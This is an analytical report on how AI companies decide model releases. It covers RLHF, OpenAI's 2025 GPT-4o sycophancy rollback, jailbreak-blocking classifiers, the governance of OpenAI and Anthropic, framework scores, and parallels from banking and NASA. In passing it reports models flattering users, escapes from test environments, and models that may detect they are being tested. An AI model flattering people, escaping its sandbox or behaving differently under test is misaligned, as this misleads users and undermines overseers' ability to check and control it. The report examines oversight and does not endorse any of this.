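Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the most widely used tool to come out of alignment research. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted a way to train AI systems on goals that people can recognize but can't easily write down.

People look at two examples of a system's behavior and choose the better one. A separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The system then trains by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model, which can judge far more attempts than people could. The researchers used about 900 of these comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, although nobody had written a formula for one.

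OpenAI later applied the method to language models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI made the new models the default for developers in January 2022 and trained ChatGPT in a similar way.

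Product teams could want this method without caring about alignment. Their expensive models often ignored what customers asked for, and the method dealt with that uncertainty better than anything else available. They could also measure its effect by counting how often people preferred the new answers. If the research on champions is right, a safety method that improves the product should spread this way, though the case is too well known to be a fresh test of that research.

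Training models with human feedback did less for the position of the researchers who developed it, because OpenAI's product groups could use the method without asking alignment researchers what else worried them. The company kept using it after Leike and others left in 2024 and the Superalignment team ended, which shows that a method can stay influential after its inventors have lost their influence.

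Whether RLHF made AI safer overall is disputed. Critics argue that it turned language models into products people would pay for, which sped up the race to build stronger ones. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what models could do, and that progress would then have jumped more suddenly later. Both could be partly right, and neither claim is easy to test.

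An April 2025 incident showed what can happen once the method belongs to product development. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, partly by training it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that results from its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update.

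The testers were right, but OpenAI gave more weight to favorable numbers. It later called the launch a mistake, promised to add tests for flattery, and said it would let behavior problems block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative. The new tests would give testers a better tool. The second commitment is more ambitious because managers would have to act on expert judgment even when the measurements look fine.

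### Filters, system cards and capability tests

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes another safety tool, a filter Anthropic's researchers built to block attempts to talk a model out of its rules. An early version worked but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. In automated tests, a reworked version cut successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while raising harmless refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and using about 24% more computing power. Reducing refusals and computing use did little against attackers, but it made the filter acceptable to the people who run the product, so it counts as toolmaking in the banks' sense. In May 2025 Anthropic used classifiers of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4, a model it thought might need stronger safeguards against helping with weapons.

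System cards started with model cards, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in 2019. A model card is a short standard form for reporting what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Companies across the industry adopted the idea, but its popularity did not protect Mitchell's and Gebru's jobs, and Google had parted with both by early 2021.

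A system card can give a company's safety team a reason to make requests of other groups. If the lead tester tells a busy training group that a result is due on Thursday for the card, the request sounds less like a personal demand. But many cards now run to well over a hundred pages, and Saxon's risk managers would probably have doubted that many executives read past the first four.

Capability tests have the clearest role in a launch when a safety framework sets a threshold for them. The people planning the launch then need the result before they can finish their own work, which makes the testers central in Hickson's sense. If there is no threshold, executives consider the result as one more opinion.

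### Do useful tools win a hearing only for welcome advice?

Most of these successes helped someone do what they already wanted to do, so they may not show much about what happens when a safety team has to disappoint people. Kate, the interviewee who found everyone happy to help, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. That approach works for a flaw the team would be glad to fix, but it can't work when the honest advice is to drop the product. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) raises a related concern about banks, arguing that chief risk officers encouraged them to use risky new derivatives.

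The risk officers who regularly challenged business plans in the 15 banks Mikes studied only partly show how specialists gain influence without authority, because they had considerable authority. They could impose lending limits, and two-thirds of the officers most involved in strategy reported directly to the chief executive.

Still, a tool that people adopt because it is convenient can later produce a result they dislike. Once a company has told customers and governments that a test shows its models are safe, ignoring a bad score becomes embarrassing and perhaps legally risky. Similarly, once a filter has made one launch possible, the company will find it harder to defend the next launch without one. The objection therefore seems about half right. Useful tools get attention, but unwelcome results will affect decisions mainly where the company has settled in advance what a bad result means.

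People can also keep using a tool after it stops working. One bank's chief credit officer told Mikes that, in some circumstances, using a model "actually encourages people not to look at the case financials closely". The same could happen at Corvane after eleven models in a row have passed its hacking test. Launch managers book two days for it, the testers know which answer everyone expects, and nobody asks whether the questions are still hard enough or whether the newest model can tell it is being tested.

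The more skeptical risk officers in Mikes's study sensibly treated a model's output as the start of a discussion and were suspicious when it didn't match their experience. People in Ali and colleagues' study similarly doubted that a checklist would fix much by itself, but thought it could bring in an expert reviewer who would ask better questions. Both approaches need experts with enough time to be curious, and a company may cut that time first when a test has become routine.

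Corvane could find out whether its test has become a formality by running a drill. One group secretly trains a model to help with break-ins and sends it through the normal review. If the testers miss it, the test no longer measures the danger. If they catch it and the company keeps the launch date anyway, the test works but the company has stopped listening to the people who run it.

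## Who has the formal power to stop a release?

At the largest AI companies, when testers fail a model and the launch manager still wants to release it, the chief executive or a small group of executives usually decides, though a board can sometimes overrule them. The companies describe these arrangements in their safety frameworks, some in much more detail than others.

The table compares the written rules at three companies. The Google DeepMind column relies on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI of twelve companies' written commitments.

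| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Safety staff, sometimes with outside testers | Specialist teams, with outside testers | Internal teams |
| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group | The teams that ran the tests, after comments from colleagues | Reviewers whom the framework does not name |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body that the framework does not name |
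| Who can overrule? | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | The board, and in some cases the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not stated, but its parent company Alphabet could |
| Who must be told? | The committee, and the public for major releases | The board, the trust and the public | Government authorities in some cases, as an aim |

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, sets out how test results reach the company's leadership. Testers put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from several departments, then judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report describes the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend different conditions. OpenAI expects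 the group to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". If the group asked for another month of tests before making a recommendation, he could launch the model anyway. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the last word within the group.

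The first version of the framework, published a month after the board crisis of November 2023, required the group to send its reports to the leadership and the board at the same time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the board's explicit right to reverse a decision, which gave directors an option short of firing the chief executive. The 2025 version keeps that right but gives the board's Safety and Security Committee only "visibility into processes" and the ability to require reports, so directors must suspect a problem before they ask for a report.

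These rules don't cover internal use as clearly as public launches. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to an agent used only by the company's staff if that agent is substantially more capable than earlier systems. For its Astra model, OpenAI added a mandatory alignment test before broader internal use. In 2025, Stix and colleagues had proposed going further by giving each company a permanent board to oversee decisions about internal deployment and a permanent technical team to monitor the systems and enforce the rules.

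### The conditions set by two attorneys general

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained a stronger position in October 2025, when the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit that had controlled the business kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the conversion after obtaining 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed it.

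The most important concession is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety or security questions. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require safeguards, up to halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that it has at least delayed models. So OpenAI's chief executive has the final say within management, but people outside management can stop him from releasing a model.

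Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can use this power well. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that anyone works full time to help them oversee the company. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the corporation's board. OpenAI had agreed to add a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026 but had not named one by September. The company has not published the contract that defines a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders don't know exactly what the committee can block.

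The committee's power to halt a release is of little use if its directors don't know there is a problem. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes from test environments.

OpenAI's written rules have also fallen behind events. The Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards, which the 2025 text left undefined. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity and announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused some training and listed new protections, then restarted its largest training run on August 28, before publishing the new framework.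 The protections may have been good, but the people defining "adequate" worked for the same executives as the people who wanted to resume training, a situation that a rule written in advance should prevent.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic gives one senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, more power on paper than OpenAI gives its advisory group, which can only make recommendations. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, the officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions and made sure the policy had enough resources. Staff sent their reports to the officer and the chief executive, who shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

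The officer's independence is less clear. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belonged to the "first line", the managers who make business decisions, or the "second line", who advise and challenge them. In 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. His rank would make him hard for colleagues to ignore, but he would be judging models developed by his own side of the company.

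Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It elects some of the company's directors, and the original plan, announced in 2023, was for it to elect a majority within four years. Directors can replace a chief executive, so the trust has real power, but that power works too slowly to settle an argument about a launch two weeks away. The trust can also comment publicly, as it did in the closing commentary of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), although a document that the company publishes is an awkward place for a serious complaint.

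Anthropic has changed its policy often. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the range of insiders that its stricter security measures had to protect a model's weights from. Five more versions took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Frequent revision makes sense when models change this quickly, but it gives whoever approves the revisions some control over every threshold.

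The largest change to Anthropic's scaling policy came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that general promise with a safety roadmap, regular Risk Reports, recommendations for the whole industry, and separate commitments that depend on what competitors do. The Risk Reports give the company's reasons for continuing to develop and release its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company can now say the risk from the industry as a whole is unacceptably high and still go ahead.

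Version 3.0 also gave the trust a direct say when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, meaning the danger its model adds to what other companies' models already pose. The board and the trust must then both approve. A second opinion is sensible here because a company under pressure will find it very persuasive that its competitors are doing the same thing. For most other decisions, though, the new version made safety staff more dependent on individuals, because a tester who could once point to a rule that called for a pause now more often has to persuade someone that a pause is wise.

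### What a stock-market listing could change

Anthropic began presenting its shares to investors on November 10, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. A listing changes who can put pressure on the officer, the board and the trust, though it does not by itself take away any of their power.

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A stock market listing might make such a change less likely, because thousands of scattered investors would find it hard to organize. But it might also bring in large funds that care less about the trust than the early investors did. The effect depends largely on how many votes the new shares carry compared with those of the founders and existing investors.

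A stock market listing could also make lawsuits easier. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. In an unlisted company, only shareholders who together own at least 2% can sue over that balance. Once the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough. An investor could sue over too much caution or too little. Directors who keep good records would probably win either way, since the law gives them wide discretion.

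The daily share price may matter more than any of this. If a delay cuts the company's value by billions of dollars in an afternoon, colleagues whose savings are in the stock will complain to the officer who caused it. But the prospect of a listing did not stop Anthropic from pausing the general release of new advanced models on November 30 (Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in an essay. A chief executive can take such a step more easily than a safety officer can impose one on him.

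### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework is much less specific about people. It mentions governance reviews without identifying who conducts them, and commits to changes only "if deemed necessary", as Stelling and colleagues point out. The company aims to inform government authorities when a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses a material risk to public safety, but did not commit to publishing its test results. An outsider therefore could not say whose approval a Google model needs, though none of this shows that the company's safety staff are weak.

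At Meta, a leadership team decides whether to release a model after hearing from researchers and other reviewers. Mark Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes, so nobody inside the company can overrule him for long. Of the five companies, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the vaguest rules on who approves a release, and it had no structured way of reporting risks to senior managers or the board. xAI included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but removed them from the final version. It also released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had promised to share its test results.

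### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance, and another did it for the other three areas. Two more then checked the results for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider".

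Overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. On governance alone, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most of the low scorers could have improved by adopting competitors' practices.

The two highest-scoring companies had nearly opposite strengths. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee and 0% for an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for its officer and 10% for an advisory committee. Anthropic's arrangement depends more on one person's courage. At OpenAI, several people share the judgment, but the chief executive can disregard it.

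Companies did best at describing how they make release decisions, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They did much worse at assigning anyone to challenge those decisions. Seven scored 10% or less for having a function that can push back against management, and no company scored higher than OpenAI's 50%. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit.

The scores measure documents, so a careful company that writes little down will score lower than a careless one with good documents. They also give a company credit for having a threshold without checking whether the threshold is sensible. As disclosed in the study, SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. The Anthropic scores apply to version 2.2 of its framework, which the company has since replaced. A gap of one or two points between companies means nothing,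 but the shortage of people with a duty to object appears across the industry and is hard to attribute to the scoring method.

### "Who Can Say No?"

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) sets a stricter test. It asks every AI company to state who inside it can stop a model, rather than only recommend a delay, and who answers for the decision to go ahead. It also asks who outside the company checks that decision, and what happens when AI helps build new models faster than anyone can check them.

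An acceptable answer has to name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number that someone else can verify. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that none exists. An untested stop authority is, in their words, "a claim, not a fact". They don't want companies to compete over how many launches they stop, because frequent stops may mean earlier controls are poor. They would rather know how many decisions changed after somebody objected.

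By this standard, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does fairly well. It has a named chair and a date, and it has formally delayed releases twice, though the public doesn't know which models or why. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fails the first question because it can't stop a release.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also distinguish an evaluator from a supervisor. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. An evaluator working inside the company can see a lot and publish a warning. A supervisor would also have independent funding, a fixed escalation path for concerns, and authority to halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a certain capability level. They suggest telling the two apart by asking who can fire the person and who pays their pension.

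They also propose that companies record each major decision before acting on it, including any warning and the name of whoever overrode it. They want companies to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. If the checks fall further behind, the person with the power to stop a release will be deciding about a model that the company has already replaced.

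The proposal has difficulties, some of which the paper acknowledges. A supervisor would still depend on the company for information, and executives might write their records mainly to protect themselves. The governance theories behind the proposal explain its design but don't show that it would work. A company that gave an outsider the power to stop it would also be constrained while its competitors carried on. Partly for this reason, the proposal's first step is only for companies to publish who holds which powers. This would take little effort, and it would have settled several of the uncertainties about Google DeepMind and OpenAI described above.

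### Internal audit and its limits

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check whether a company's controls work and report directly to its board. They are standard in banks and listed companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses what auditors could examine at an AI company: the model itself, such as whether a filter blocks harmful answers; the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring; or governance, including who approves releases and what happens when someone overrides a warning.

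Governance audits cost the least of these and stay valid longest, because committees change more slowly than models. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, delay releases and soon go out of date. Gomez and colleagues favor a small internal team under a chief audit executive, with outside specialists brought in when needed. They also suggest auditing different subjects on different schedules. A yearly audit would be too slow for models, since major releases were already coming about every 110 days in the figures they cite.

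The main objection is that auditors check process, not judgment. An auditor at Corvane could confirm that the testers asked all 300 questions, that the report reached the right executive, and that she signed it on time, and still not notice that the questions had become too easy or that her decision was terrible. Stelling and colleagues make the same distinction, giving limited credit for audits that check compliance rather than whether the controls reduce risk. A clean audit could even make things worse by making a bad decision look officially approved.

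Gomez and colleagues' audits of the model would answer part of this objection, because they check whether the tests reflect what a model can really do. But an auditor who redoes the testers' work needs the testers' expertise, and few people have it. An auditor also usually wouldn't know better than the chief executive how much risk is worth accepting.

Even so, process failures do serious damage, as when OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the May 2026 warning about agents' messages. An auditor might have found that failure by tracing a few warnings from the people who raised them to the people who could act. Such tracing could be the most useful thing an auditor does for a safety team with only advisory power, because it would give the team proof that its advice had reached decision-makers.

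### What the law requires inside a company

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the most detailed rules on internal responsibility. Companies can sign it voluntarily as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the code's eighth safety commitment, companies must assign clear responsibility for overseeing serious risks, managing them, monitoring how well others manage them, and providing assurance that these arrangements work. One recognized way to comply includes giving the monitoring job to an executive who does not also run research or product development. A board or similar body must make sure the people responsible have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Gomez and colleagues note that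 the board must receive the assurance results, but the company can choose who does the assurance work.

This is closer to a protected budget than anything OpenAI's Superalignment team had, though the code does not set an amount. It is also relevant to OpenAI's July 2026 reorganization, which put the head of safety under an executive who runs research. That does not necessarily violate the code, because OpenAI can give the monitoring job to someone else, but it would have to be able to identify that person.

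California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance and covers risks from internal use, and to follow what they publish. Developers choose the rules themselves, and the law does not require a risk officer, a minimum budget or a veto for the safety team. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it is still unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a broadly similar approach.

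A law that punishes companies for breaking promises gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, and Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new document lacks the commitment to stop developing a model with Critical abilities, for example, and under it OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. OpenAI describes the document as a legal baseline and says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework where its own practice goes further. Both descriptions can be true, but if so, OpenAI's stronger promises have less legal force.

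The legal framework also divides responsibility among OpenAI's companies. One American subsidiary is responsible for compliance in California, and the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees risk for EU purposes. The Irish directors could perhaps keep a model out of Europe, but they seem very unlikely to stop a launch in San Francisco. Several officials can propose changes to the framework, including the head of Preparedness, a post Dylan Scandinaro has since left.

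### When advice is enough, and when a veto is empty

An adviser can be very powerful if ignoring the advice has serious consequences. Suppose Corvane's advisory group writes to the chief executive that the new model should not go out because it can break into hospital networks. He can launch anyway, but the letter is on file, and if someone attacks a hospital with the model, the victims' lawyers will ask for it. A regulator may ask why he overrode the company's own experts, and two of those experts may resign. These risks make him more likely to accept a three-week delay to build a filter, which gives the advisers most of what they wanted.

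A safety team can influence a release through advice only if other people can find out what it advised. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits, which makes it harder for an executive to override the group quietly. An informal spoken warning doesn't have this effect. Advisers also have to use strong language rarely, because a chief executive who receives a dire letter before every launch will stop taking the letters seriously. Staff need some protection when they put warnings in writing, which whistleblower rules can partly provide.

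A formal veto can be much weaker than this kind of advice. Suppose Corvane's head of risk can block any launch, but the chief executive can replace her whenever he likes. If she blocks a model in March, he can replace her in April with her deputy, who approves it in May, all without breaking any rules. More likely, she expects this and approves the model in March with a few conditions, so the veto appears never to have been needed.

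Some of the real powers described above have the same weakness. OpenAI's leadership can decline to reappoint members of its Safety Advisory Group after a year, and a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can rewrite the trust's powers. A company can reduce the problem by giving the holder of a veto a fixed term and independent pay, and by letting only the board remove her and requiring it to publish its reasons. She would also need her own staff so that she didn't have to rely on the launch team to tell her what to worry about.

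Rules can't make colleagues cooperate, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023. But outsiders could learn a good deal from what happens to the people who hold these powers. If someone blocked a profitable launch and still had the same job and staff a year later, the next person who wanted to refuse would have good reason to believe the power was real.

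## Do independent safety functions work in banking and spaceflight?

AI companies created their risk officers and safety committees too recently for anyone to know whether they prevent harm. Banks and NASA have employed people in similar jobs for decades. The comparison of Saxon and Anglo, the two British banks, showed how risk managers gain influence, but not whether banks with influential risk managers lose less money, which larger studies have examined.

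### An index of risk managers' strength

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) that together held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, it recorded six facts about each company, mostly from public filings. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were about the board committee that oversaw risk: whether any of its independent directors had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average for such committees.

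They combined the six facts into one score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum that best captures the differences among banks. They therefore didn't have to choose the weights themselves. Many risk functions were weak by these measures. The risk officer was among the five best-paid people in only about a fifth of the yearly observations, and in 69% of all observations no independent director on the risk committee had a background in finance.

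Ellul and Yerramilli measured each bank's extreme losses by averaging its share returns on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 12 days. The average bank's shares fell 4.7% on such a day. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had smaller extreme losses during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better share returns. In a 2010 draft, which used 74 banks and a slightly different measure of extreme losses, Ellul and Yerramilli found that high-scoring banks held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the center of the crisis. This suggests they had avoided some of the danger and were not just lucky.

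### Did strong risk managers make banks safer?

A cautious bank might take few risks and also hire a strong risk officer, without the officer causing the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each year's losses with the previous year's score. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between banks, such as a conservative culture. Because a bank's culture can change, they used two more statistical methods. One predicted a bank's score from changes at similar banks, and the other used the bank's own history of risk. They concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

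Another of their findings shows why this is hard. Banks that suffered badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next 11 years, and they did not strengthen them any faster. Some banks apparently have a lasting appetite for risk that even heavy losses don't change.

The reporting line seems to matter too. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined up to 372 American banks in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* and found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis. Mikes's findings on two risk officers outside banking appear to conflict with this, because both kept their influence after moving further from the chief executive, but those officers acted as helpers. Direct access to the board is probably most useful when the risk officer disagrees with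 the chief executive, which is more likely when a risky business is making a lot of money.

### Banks that appointed a risk officer because they had to

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Because the law forced some banks to create these roles, researchers could better test cause and effect.

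Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared the banks that the law had forced to change with banks that already complied, then compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and the first comparison gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it.

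The two sets of results are compatible. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much rank, pay and board attention the risk function had, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether the post existed. A bank can obey the law by appointing someone and then ignoring them. The later study is limited because few banks are close to the thresholds and other parts of the law may have hidden a small effect. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that an AI company becomes safer when it appoints a head of safety.

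Appointing a risk officer might also do harm. The study of bank derivatives by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin gives two reasons why risk officers could have encouraged risky trading. According to Dobbin, the officers came in seeking the highest return for a given amount of risk, and the new derivatives appeared to offer that. Pernell explained in an American Sociological Association press release that the officers reduced the cushions banks kept against losses because these did not serve shareholders. The other reason is moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something that seems responsible. Once a bank had a risk officer, its other managers may have worried less about risk. Executives at an AI company could react the same way to hiring a well-known safety researcher, though nobody has tested this.

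### The silent safety program

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-ring seals.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited the safety staff to the conference call held the night before the launch to discuss the cold. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the head of quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware.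 OpenAI's head of safety now has a similar reporting line.

The safety staff had missed a pattern in their own records. In the shuttle's first nine flights, NASA found only one problem with the O-rings in these joints, but from the tenth flight on it found damage or leaks on more than half. Marshall's head of quality admitted that if you look at the data properly, it "just jumps off the page at you". Lack of independence doesn't fully explain this failure. In 1983, to streamline paperwork, the safety director at another NASA center had himself proposed a change that stopped reports of flight safety problems from reaching the shuttle program's managers.

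Project managers could also waive launch constraints they had imposed themselves. After serious seal damage in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, imposed a launch constraint, a formal reason not to fly. He then waived it for six flights in a row without the top shuttle managers knowing.

### Who had to prove what

On the conference call, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching if the seals were colder than 53°F, the coldest they had been on any previous flight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. Mulloy rejected their reasoning, and another NASA manager said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for a break. During the break, one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then approved the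 launch.

Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident explains how this happened. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. That night, Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He couldn't, because nobody had flown the seals at such a low temperature. Because the burden of proof was reversed, the lack of data counted in favor of launching when it should have been a reason to wait.

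The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose Corvane builds ten models, two of them dangerous, and has two weeks to test each one. The tests give a clear answer for half of the safe models and half of the dangerous ones. If the company launches every model that the testers can't prove dangerous, it releases all eight safe models and one dangerous one. If, with the same testers and results, it holds back every model that nobody has proved safe, it releases no dangerous models but delays four safe ones.

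Those four delays are a drawback. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in the 1960s that too much attention to future threats can discourage people from bold projects. In *Risk Management*, Kaplan (2016) disputes that stronger risk management has this effect. Either way, a company would reasonably accept more delays to prevent an attack on a hospital than to prevent an embarrassing chatbot answer.

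### From Challenger to Columbia

The Challenger commission recommended a safety office with its own staff and direct authority across NASA, independent of the programs it checked. NASA created an office at its headquarters in July 1986 but didn't give its head direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in the agency. Those staff still depended on other parts of NASA for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, identified central funding as a way to make them independent, but NASA did not adopt it.

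In January 2003, a piece of foam from the fuel tank struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. The shuttle broke apart on its way home on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam. It found that shuttle managers decided how much safety work to "buy" from the safety offices, so the safety experts' jobs depended on the programs they were supposed to check. One safety official held four roles at different levels of NASA and was expected to assess his own work independently.

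Safety staff attended the important meetings about Columbia, unlike those before the Challenger launch in 1986, but they said very little. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said this was because they had no resources or technical capability of their own. They could either accept the shuttle program's analysis or argue against people who nearly always had more information.

Engineers worried about the foam had asked for pictures of the wing, but shuttle managers refused. The engineers then had to show that Columbia was in danger without pictures that might have provided the evidence. They relied on a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller than the foam. The board wrote that NASA had "inverted" the burden of proof, 17 years after Lund had described the same problem.

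### A separate technical authority

As well as a stronger safety office, the Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's engineering standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, and check that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only this authority could grant waivers, which let a shuttle fly with a part that does not meet the standard. Board member Stephen Turcotte told FlightGlobal's Graham Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins". NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

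NASA had come to grant safety waivers routinely. It listed 4,222 shuttle items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

The board's main model was the US Navy. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy started the SUBSAFE program, in which managers can't relax a safety requirement without approval from the separate groups that own the requirement and check compliance. The Navy's nuclear propulsion program also keeps technical decisions away from people responsible for budgets and schedules. Its director serves at least eight years, and its ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. However, the board chose successful organizations to study and did not look for failed organizations with the same structure.

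### What NASA did next

NASA made its chief engineer the new technical authority. It also set up an Engineering and Safety Center, which NASA (2004) described as providing independent testing, analysis and review across the agency. An outside task group judged in 2005 that NASA had met 12 of the Columbia board's 15 conditions for flying again, including a plan for the new authority. Seven of the task group's members added a separate statement criticizing NASA's leaders for a lack of rigor. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had advised the board, warned in a history volume from NASA (2006) that tight budgets and schedule pressure had continued after the accident.

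NASA later divided the authority among engineering, safety and medical staff and funded them separately from the programs. They could take a disagreement up to NASA's administrator.

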